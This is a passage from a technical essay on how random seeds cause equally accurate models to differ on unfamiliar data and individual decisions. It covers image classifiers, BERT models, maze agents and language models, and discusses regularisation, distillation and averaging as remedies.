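*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Held-out scores cannot be used to tell which of these models will work well on data from other sources, so how well the returned model works there depends on an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

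In the two-weight model from the second section, suppose all the training and test inputs have the form (a, a), with target 2a. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the training data exactly and get a perfect test score. But at the input (1, 0), the three runs in that section predict 1, 2 and 0.

Underspecification differs from a mismatch between the training data and the task. In some photographs of skin lesions, for example, doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous with surgical ink. A classifier gets its best test score on such photographs by relying on the ink, so we would expect every seed to produce this fault. If the procedure is underspecified, only some seeds produce the fault, and we can't tell which from the test scores.

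D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with different seeds, confirmed that their ordinary test scores agreed, and then ran stress tests on them, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

### Photographs and medical images

In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds. In a second, they did 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The BiT runs also used three different distributions of starting weights, so they varied in more than the seed. The table below shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The altered images are ImageNet photographs with each alteration at its strongest level, and ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

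| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is far too large to be noise from a finite test set. If errors on different images were independent, that noise would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points over ImageNet's 50,000 test images, but the measured standard deviation was 2.4. Average accuracy was only 20%, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on unaltered images did not predict which runs would do well on pixelated ones. On images with altered brightness, the spread was barely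 larger than test-set noise could explain.

Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Much of this increase is probably due to ObjectNet's images being harder, because disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate on both sets. The variation in accuracy between runs is better evidence of real differences. On ObjectNet, it was larger than it would be if errors were spread randomly over the runs (p = 0.002), though not on ImageNet (p = 0.20).

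D'Amour and colleagues also tested two medical systems, fine-tuning each with ten seeds. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They scored each network by how often it ranked a random diseased image above a random healthy one. This score varied more between seeds on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The difference was significant (p = 0.007) even though the new camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary set. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera.

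The other system classified skin conditions, and its accuracy varied more between seeds within some skin types than overall. This evidence is weaker because scores from small groups of images are noisy. The spread was clearly larger than in random groups of the same size for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for general readers, presents the skin result without mentioning sampling noise.

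### Agents that go for colour or shape

The seed can also affect what a trained agent pursues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to move through a small maze by trial and error. In the first experiment, agents were rewarded only for reaching a yellow line. The test replaced that line with a yellow gem and a line of another colour, and recorded which one the agent reached first. Most agents still moved efficiently, and a trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves.

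When the line was red, most of the 100 agents went for the yellow gem. When it was green, many went for the line and others for the gem. So some seeds seemed to produce agents that follow colour, while others produced agents that seemed to follow shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of this to the way a computer stores colour. The network receives each picture as three tables of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green tables. An agent can therefore find the yellow line using either table and earn the same reward. On a black background, a green line does not show up in the red table, so an agent that relies on that table can detect only the gem, while one that relies on the green table can detect both objects.

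Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line explained 56% of the variance in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, so colour tables account for much but not all of the behaviour. Agents trained to reach a red line, which appears in only one table, should all have made the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Instead, the agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

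Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The search covered 22 measurements per agent and looked for anything unusual, so it was likely to turn up some unique agents. Still, an experiment with five or ten seeds would almost certainly have missed this behaviour.

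These experiments used a deliberately simple maze. The seed also changed the maze layouts each agent trained on, so the agents did not have identical training data.

### Equal pre-training loss, unequal fine-tuning

Some differences appear only when a model learns something new. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park pre-trained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The runs differed only in initialisation and data order. The training text described an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each identified by a code such as p_6400. It stated relations such as the distance between two cities, but not the cities' coordinates. A network could learn to predict these relations by forming an internal map.

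Each model then learned a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each joined two cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The main test combined cities from both groups. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing would score 0.06, and the study treats scores up to 0.205 as a failure to generalise.

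The final pre-training losses were within a 5% band, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 runs, 216 failed to generalise and only 15 reached 0.30. Most runs, including many that failed to generalise, did well on new examples that did not mix the groups, where median accuracy was 0.89.

Choosing runs by their pre-training loss would have helped little. Loss explained 17% of the variance in accuracy on new combinations, and the 27 runs with the lowest losses included only two of the best 15, close to the 1.5 expected by chance. Accuracy also varied by a similar amount, from 0.08 to 0.45, when the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point at which each had reached the same loss.

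The pre-training seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, accounting for 73.6% of the variance in an experiment with 43 randomly chosen pre-training seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each. An experiment with seven pre-training seeds gave 89.9%, but the researchers had chosen those seeds to cover the full range from bad to good, which inflates the figure. Typical differences between the 43 seeds were modest, with a standard deviation of 0.036, so the sevenfold range comes largely from a few exceptional runs.

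To separate the effects of initialisation and data order, the study took ten seeds and pre-trained a model for every combination of their initialisations and data orders. A seed's original score had little correlation with how well its initialisation did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initialisations (0.02). The best seed's initialisation averaged only 0.15 with the other nine data orders. The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the seeds it came from (0.30 and 0.25). A good result seems to depend on the combination, but with only ten seeds and one run per combination, initialisation or data order alone could still have a moderate effect.

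The differences probably reflect more than what remains of the starting weights, unlike in the linear model. The study used a weight decay of 0.01 and a step size that began at 0.0006. If the step size falls steadily to zero over the 656,000 steps, weight decay alone shrinks a weight that the data do not affect to about 14% of its starting value. The runs more likely differ because they form different internal maps early in training and then keep them. The study's plots of these maps at ten points in training show this pattern.

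### Copying an internal map

The study then tested whether the internal map causes the difference. A network's representation of a city is the activity of its fifth layer (out of six) when it reads the city's code. The researchers copied this representation from a good run, the teacher, to a bad one in two stages:

1. Continue pre-training the bad run with an added penalty on the squared distance between its fifth-layer activity and the teacher's.
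2. Fine-tune it on the angle task with the penalty still in place.

Accuracy on new combinations rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one bad run and from 0.07 to 0.27 in another. Training these two models to match the teacher's output probabilities instead left both at 0.07, although their next-symbol predictions became more like the teacher's. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs on familiar text and still differ in how well they learn a new task.

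In a separate version of the experiment, the researchers gave the network each city's true coordinates, and accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates between cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry rather than the extra input.

These results are good evidence that the representation matters, but they don't show which of its properties matters. Simple summaries of the map's geometry hardly correlated with accuracy. In a shorter test with 29 teachers, a teacher's own score after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict how much it helped (correlation −0.21). Its score after fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to its representation predicted this better. Which runs count as good therefore depends partly on the fine-tuning method.

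The study repeated the transfer with the PolyPythias language models described in the third section, using the ten seeds of the 160-million-weight model and the ten of the 410-million-weight model. The models learned invented facts about which city each of 400 people lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, they also saw questions that combined the two facts, such as which country the person lives in. The test used combined questions about the other 160.

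After ordinary fine-tuning, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones. Copying a deep layer from a strong seed raised the worst small model's score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that penalised changes to the model's own representation reached 0.26 at the same layer. In the larger models, copying from one of two deep layers beat the control in 22 of 24 settings, but copying from early layers improved scores little or not at all.

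The replication shows that representations can also be transferred between language models trained on real text. It is weaker evidence of how much seeds matter, because each range comes from ten models with one fine-tuning run each, and the facts were still artificial. The city experiment may also overstate the effect of the seed. Its starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, five times the value in the experiment with true coordinates, and larger starting weights can have more influence on the trained model. Nobody has tested whether the seed has such a large effect on fine-tuning in much bigger models.

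### What stays the same in language models

Earlier work with BERT found a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tests. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed in data order and in the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary sentence pairs, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

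McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to defeat simple rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of test sentences, but ranged from 5% to 55% in the sixth, which includes these swapped sentences.

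The successful and unsuccessful runs also seem to have reached different minima. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that grouping the 100 runs by success on this category gave essentially the same groups as grouping them by loss barriers.

All of McCoy's runs shared one pre-trained model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pre-training itself with 25 seeds and fine-tuned each model five times. The next table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

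| Task | Same pre-training seed | Different pre-training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| The same, on misleading pairs | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pre-training seed reduced agreement by one to four points on the ordinary tasks and by six on the misleading pairs. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training seeds.

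Sellam and colleagues also tested how the models decide whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was stable at 62.6% ± 1.2, but a measure of gender bias varied widely. This measure, the correlation between a model's tendency to link occupations with male or female pronouns and the real share of women in those occupations, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Averaged over five training runs of the pronoun classifier, the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.11 between pre-training seeds. The standard deviation would have been 0.05 if pre-training made no difference, so the pre-training seed accounts for roughly 80% of the variance in these averages.

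The bias varied more across seeds than the benefit of a remedy did. Further training on text with swapped pronouns reduced the correlation for most seeds, by 0.16 on average (p = 0.001). A researcher with only one model could therefore learn little about how biased BERT models generally are, but would probably still find that the remedy helps.

The PolyPythias provide more recent evidence of stability in text generators. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds and went through the same stages of learning at about the same time. They also trained simple classifiers to recover seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the hidden layers, and got similar results across seeds.

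Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers in accuracy. Both were models of the largest size, 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Their weight statistics looked abnormal long before their scores fell, but these statistics could not yet give a useful early warning because predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The models agreed less on individual answers than on average scores. The final kappa of about 0.5, reported in the third section, means that two models chose the same answer to roughly 62% of questions, assuming four equally common options. The gender-bias scores also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mainly to small or poorly written tests. Test size may also partly explain the differences in BERT, since its bias measure used only 60 occupations. But when Sellam and colleagues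 retrained the pronoun classifier 25 times for each of five pre-training seeds, one seed still differed from the others, so some of the difference is probably real.

### Where the spread is harmless

The argument that seed differences are mostly harmless relies on test data similar to the training data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that most of the spread in the scores of well-trained image classifiers comes from having a finite test set. In D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unaltered images also varied no more than random errors would explain. Their evidence of harm comes from other images, so the two positions are compatible.

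Differences between seeds can also matter on familiar data, as with the unstable BERT-Large runs in the fourth section. It is safe to rely on the average only if training is stable, and a few repeated runs are usually enough to check this.

How much the seed matters on unfamiliar data depends on how that data differs from the training data. The seed mattered a lot for pixelated images and little for images with altered brightness. It also mattered for sentences with swapped subjects and objects, but much less for most of the other misleading sentences. The training data may determine how a model handles one kind of change but not another, and the ordinary test score does not show which kinds it determines.

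How much these differences matter in practice depends on the inputs the model will receive. McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences are rare in ordinary text, so a large spread on them may have little effect on most users. An eye clinic, however, could realistically start using a new type of camera, and even a moderate spread on its images could affect patients.

### Individual decisions

Models that are equally accurate on average can also give different predictions for the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study of it by Marx and colleagues and describe their own work as complementary.

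When McCoy and colleagues tested 100 runs on ordinary sentence pairs, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. However, all 100 runs were correct on only 66% of the examples and all were wrong on 5%. For the remaining 28%, whether the answer was right depended on the seed. Comparing two runs can therefore greatly understate how many answers would change with a different seed.

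Suppose the cases are loan applications, and 70% of seeds would approve each applicant in a certain group. If the runs are calibrated in the sense of the fourth section, 70% of this group would repay. The lender trains and uses only one network, so each applicant in the group has a 30% chance of rejection that depends only on the seed.

Disagreement between seeds can cause avoidable errors even when, as here, every seed is equally good for the lender on average. A single run is wrong about this group 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Approving everyone in the group, as a majority vote over many seeds would do, is wrong only 30% of the time.

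Any cut-off has arbitrary effects on borderline cases, and a different training sample would also have changed some decisions. But the seed can affect predictions more than the sample does. On all four tasks in the experiments by Jain and Bates described in the previous section, changing the seed affected predictions more than reweighting the data did. A lender also has a reason to use the data it has collected, but usually has no reason to prefer one seed to another.

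The seed can also change which signals a model relies on. D'Amour and Heller report that it affected how much models predicting acute kidney injury relied on the patient's physiology or on how the hospital operates. Two hospitals could therefore train the same model on the same records from different seeds, get equal test scores, and receive different warnings about the same patient.

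## Does stronger regularisation make runs agree, and what else does?

In models with fixed random features, a regularisation penalty sharply reduces the variance between seeds where that variance would otherwise be largest. The evidence for deep networks is mixed. In one set of image classifiers, weight decay lowered disagreement by about as much as it lowered the error rate, but in another experiment it made training more sensitive to small disturbances. Training networks to match each other's predictions reduced disagreement further. Averaging runs also helps, but it only reduces variation from sources that differ between those runs.

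### The peak in random-feature models

In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) analyse a network with one hidden layer whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so the P hidden neurons compute fixed random features of the input. Training adjusts only the P output weights, by least squares with an L2 (ridge) penalty. This problem has a single solution, so runs differ only because their features differ. Antisymmetrical initialisation would not remove this variance, which comes from the random kernel, not the initial function.

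The theory divides the expected squared error on new inputs into four parts:

- noise variance, from random noise in the training targets;
- initialisation variance, from the random features;
- sampling variance, from the choice of training inputs;
- bias, the error that remains after averaging over all three.

With almost no penalty and a fixed number of training examples, N, the test error rises steeply as P approaches N, where the model can just fit the data, and falls again as P grows further. This is called double descent. The peak comes entirely from noise variance and initialisation variance, which both grow without limit at P = N as the penalty goes to zero, while sampling variance and bias stay finite. For large P, initialisation variance falls in proportion to 1/P.

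One feature and one training example are enough to show the cause. If the feature has the value φ at the training input and the target is 1, the fitted output weight is

a = φ/(φ² + λ)

Without a penalty this is 1/φ, which is enormous for any seed whose feature happens to be close to zero at the training input. Here are two seeds:

| φ | Output weight, λ = 0 | Training prediction, λ = 0 | Output weight, λ = 0.01 | Training prediction, λ = 0.01 |
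|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

At a new input where both features equal 1, the predictions equal the output weights, so the penalty narrows the gap between the runs from 19 to about 3. With λ = 0.01, no run can have an output weight above 5. But the penalty also makes the runs disagree at the training input, where they agreed exactly without it. A penalty can therefore reduce seed variance on new inputs while introducing some on the training data.

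The penalty matters less when there are many more features than examples. For one example and P features, the denominator contains the sum of the squares of all P feature values, which is rarely close to zero.

### Averaging in the same models

Averaging the outputs of K networks with different random features, all trained on the same data, also shrinks the peak. The formula of d'Ascoli and colleagues for the expected error can be written as

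error with K runs = error with infinitely many runs + V/K

where V is the seed variance averaged over inputs and datasets. Ten runs therefore remove 90% of V. In one comparison, an infinite average with almost no penalty always beat a single model with the best possible penalty. The best penalty also became weaker as K grew, as in the experiments on tuning whole ensembles described earlier.

This derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous, although its predictions closely matched simulations. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive exact formulas with random matrix theory and locate the source of the peak more precisely. They split the variance into a part due to initialisation alone, a part due to the data alone and a part due to their interaction:

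V_total = V_P + V_D + V_PD

Only the interaction V_PD becomes infinite at the threshold. In the one-feature example, whether φ is close to zero depends on both the random weights and the training input, so no initialisation is bad for every dataset. Averaging over k_P initialisations and k_D independent datasets gives

V_P/k_P + V_D/k_D + V_PD/(k_P k_D)

so either kind of averaging is enough to remove the peak. In their model, averaging over initialisations is usually more efficient for narrow networks and averaging over datasets for wide ones.

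Ordinary networks follow this theory if their weights stay close to their starting values. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* trained five-layer networks to sort simplified CIFAR-10 images into two groups. When the weights were forced to stay near their starting values, the error of an average of 20 networks was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as predicted. When the networks had more freedom to learn features, this error instead dipped near the threshold and then rose.

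### A penalty can leave several minima

With fixed features, the penalised loss is convex and has one minimum. A deep network's loss is not convex, and penalising its weights does not necessarily make it convex. A penalty can even make the best solution harder to reach.

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They divide the possible weights into regions by which neurons are active on which training examples. With a regularisation penalty and n examples of d numbers each, nearly every region contains a best solution and no worse local minimum once the network has on the order of min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) neurons. The paper also gives a type of dataset for which this width is necessary. Earlier work had shown that, without a penalty,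 about n/d neurons are enough to make regions with bad local minima rare. For 20 examples of ten numbers each, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is two neurons without a penalty and about a million with one.

Many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, but few do so with the smallest sum of squared weights, so adding even a tiny penalty on that sum makes most of these solutions no longer optimal. Runs from different seeds can then settle at different local minima, and small starting weights can lead to a poor one even in an extremely wide network. These results are based on counting regions regardless of size, so they do not give the probability that a run gets stuck. In some of the paper's experiments with normally distributed starting weights, much narrower networks were enough.

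A penalty can also make hidden layers more alike across runs without changing the outputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove this for a linear autoencoder, a model that compresses its input into a few features and reconstructs the input from them. All its best solutions give the same reconstruction, but they can stretch the features differently. Without a penalty, gradient descent with very small steps preserves differences in stretching from the starting weights, and more data does not remove them. With weight decay, all the best solutions have the same features up to a rotation. Several of the paper's predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet its theorems' assumptions.

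*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar effect in small ReLU networks over ten seeds. The average match between individual hidden units and the variables that generated the data was 0.829 without weight decay and 0.994 with a weight decay of 0.03. But when any linear recombination of the units was allowed, the match was near 0.999 with or without weight decay. Weight decay seems to have changed how the networks arranged the information more than what information they contained.

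### Why weight decay can raise barriers

In the perturbation study described in the third section, Kwok and colleagues also compared training settings for small image classifiers. Training was more stable, meaning that a disturbance of a given size led to a lower loss barrier, with each of these changes:

- a warm-up ten times as long, which keeps the step size lower early in training;
- batches four times as large;
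- a wider, shallower network with a similar number of weights.

Weight decay and the Adam optimiser made training less stable. No setting removed the instability at the start, even when the wider network was combined with the longer warm-up. The study tested weight decay only by switching it off, so we cannot tell how stability depends on the strength of the decay.

This finding is compatible with the random-feature results because they concern different quantities. The random-feature theory describes the variance of predictions in a model with a single minimum, whereas a barrier can be high even between identical functions, as the third section showed. This can also happen with a penalty, as in the model θ₁θ₂x from the second section. With the target 1 at x = 1 and the penalty λ(θ₁² + θ₂²), there are two minima for λ below 1, at θ₁ = θ₂ = √(1 − λ) and θ₁ = θ₂ = −√(1 − λ). Both give the function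 (1 − λ)x. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the output is zero. For λ = 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 at each minimum and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 0.99 although the two runs agree on every input.

Real networks can also make similar predictions despite large barriers between their weights. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 transformers trained on a number theory problem had such barriers but gave the same answer to 99.2% of test questions on average. So weight decay could raise the barriers between networks while making their predictions more alike. Kwok and colleagues did not report disagreement at each setting, so their results do not show whether this happened in their experiment.

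Weight decay may affect stability through the sharpness of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes in the most curved direction. For a loss of (S/2)w², which has sharpness S, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In practice, sharpness tends to rise during training until it is near 2/η, then oscillate around that level.

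Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured how weight decay changes this process. It slowed the rise in sharpness in every network they tried. In convolutional networks, the usual type for images, it also damped the oscillations. In plain fully connected networks, strong enough weight decay lowered the level at which sharpness settled. With a step size of 0.02, sharpness settled near 80 instead of the expected 100. In their model, this drop occurs because weight decay pulls the network towards less curved parts of the loss, which can outweigh the tendency of training to increase sharpness.

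Weight decay therefore made individual runs smoother in these experiments, so it probably doesn't separate runs simply by increasing sharpness. However, Saether and colleagues trained on 5,000 images and used the whole dataset in every step. They also did not compare runs from different starts, and two smooth runs can still end far apart.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the activity inside a network, offer another possible explanation. Halving all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves the function unchanged but doubles their gradient, so each step is four times as large relative to their size. Weight decay keeps these weights small and so acts like a larger step size. A longer warm-up, which reduces the early step size, had the opposite effect on stability to weight decay. Kwok and colleagues did not test this explanation.

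### Disagreement at different strengths of weight decay

Direct measurements of disagreement are more relevant to the simple claim than barriers are. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-56 with and without weight decay, using ten runs for each setting:

| Dataset | Weight decay | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
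| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 31.4% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0001 | 26.7% | 26.8% |

Weight decay reduced disagreement by about a third on CIFAR-10 and a sixth on CIFAR-100, but it reduced the error by almost as much. Disagreement was close to the error rate in all four cases, as expected under calibration as defined in the fourth section. The runs may have agreed more simply because they were more often right. The benefit to a user is the same either way, but these results give no reason to expect a stronger penalty to increase agreement once it stops improving accuracy.

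In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) varied weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1 on three chemistry datasets and found no detectable change in disagreement between runs. Each run used a different random resample of the training data as well as a different seed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the seed.

The penalties were also weak. With a step size of 0.001 and about 500 to 600 steps, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight that the data do not affect by only 5% or 6%, assuming the usual form of the AdamW optimiser, which multiplies weight decay by the step size. The product of penalty strength and training time (see the second section) was far below 1 at every setting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strong regularisation. Very strong penalties may not help, since the regression networks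 in the fifth section became more variable again at the strongest settings.

### Distillation and co-distillation

A more direct approach is to train networks to agree. In distillation, a new network learns to match the averaged predictions of several trained networks. The result costs no more to use than an ordinary network, but training includes all the teachers. Co-distillation instead trains two networks at the same time and penalises differences between their predicted probabilities:

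loss = L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + β × (average difference between their predictions)

The difference is a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. After training, one of the two networks can be thrown away.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared these methods and a third, which penalises unconfident predictions. A confident prediction is less likely to change class when the probabilities shift slightly. The table shows disagreement between networks from separate training runs, so the two networks in a co-distilled pair are never compared with each other.

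| Method | Training cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 5.7% | 26.8% | 15.2% |
| Confidence penalty | 1× | 5.6% | 26.6% | 14.9% |
| Distillation from two networks | 3× | 4.5% | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 4.3% | 17.7% | 11.5% |
| Co-distillation and confidence penalty | 2× | 4.2% | 17.1% | 11.1% |

Co-distillation alone reduced disagreement by a quarter on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and by a third on CIFAR-100. It also raised accuracy on all three datasets but, unlike weight decay, it reduced disagreement much more than error. On CIFAR-100, error fell by 3.3 points to 23.4%, while disagreement fell to 17.7%. Different runs must therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes, so disagreement between co-distilled networks would be a less reliable sign of error.

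The confidence penalty did little by itself and made the predicted probabilities less reliable. On ImageNet it raised the calibration error from 0.037 to 0.062, whereas co-distillation lowered it to 0.024.

Some changes that need less compute may also help. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that keeping a running average of the weights consistently reduced disagreement between three seeds across several datasets and architectures. The method requires only one run and a second copy of the weights. It probably works by smoothing out the influence of the last few batches. If so, it would not bring together runs that separated early in training.

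Another proposal is to use smooth activation functions. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so a tiny difference between two runs can switch a neuron's gradient on in one and off in the other. A smooth function avoids this jump and might slow the growth of small differences, but the runs would still start from different weights.

### Averaging only removes what varies

When networks predict a number, averaging K independent runs divides the seed variance by K, but training and use each take K times the compute. Averaging does not reduce variation that all K runs share. Prastalo and Jablonka demonstrated this on nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training molecules or materials. Two ordinary networks trained on different resamples of the same data differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

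They then replaced each network with an average of five. When the five shared a resample and differed only in seed, disagreement between averages changed by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine datasets. When each of the five used its own resample, a method called bagging, disagreement fell by 40% to 54% on every dataset. Adlam and Pennington's formula explains the contrast, since averaging over initialisations does not change V_D.

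The choice of data seems to have mattered much more than the seed here. Jain and Bates found the reverse in the experiments described in the sixth section, perhaps because they used larger networks and mostly larger datasets. Measuring both sources of variation is therefore worthwhile before choosing what to average.

Prastalo and Jablonka also combined bagging with co-distillation, training two networks on different resamples and penalising differences between their predictions. This reduced disagreement by a median of 65% and took twice the compute of ordinary training. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on one dataset. With a pre-trained image network, the same penalty strength lowered accuracy by 26 points, and a penalty 30 times weaker avoided the loss. Too strong a penalty can evidently stop networks from learning the task.

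### Shared starting points and fixed seeds

Starting every run from the same pre-trained model removes one source of variation. In the previous section's MultiBERTs experiments, sharing a pre-training seed cut disagreement on ordinary inference questions by about a third. If a suitable model already exists, this requires no extra training.

The benefit of starting from a shared pre-trained network depends on the model and the task. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers were more stable when pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 than the reverse. Starting from a network only 0.24% of the way through pre-training gave barriers between runs closer to those of training from scratch. Fine-tuned models also inherit whatever the pre-training seed produced, including any bias, so they may agree partly because they have the same faults.

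Fixing the seed reduces disagreement more, but only if it controls every source of randomness. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues on a CPU, fixing only the initialisation reduced disagreement from 8.0% to 5.7%, while fixing only the batches left it at 7.9%. Fixing both eliminated disagreement on the CPU but not on a GPU, as the first section described.

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but no less arbitrary. Suppose the lender in the previous section always uses seed 42, and the resulting model rejects an applicant whom models trained from most seeds would approve. Every repeat of the training run will produce the same rejection, but only because the lender chose 42. Seed variance describes the range of functions that the training procedure can produce, and fixing the seed selects one of them without narrowing that range.

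Fixing the seed also makes the result repeatable only while everything else stays the same. Adding a few new loans to the training data changes the batches, and in the perturbation study, changing a single starting weight was enough to make two runs diverge. The next version of the lender's model could therefore reverse many decisions even with the same seed. To make decisions depend less on the seed, the lender has to average over several seeds or use a training method under which runs from different seeds agree. If the lender also fixes the seeds, an auditor can reproduce the result.
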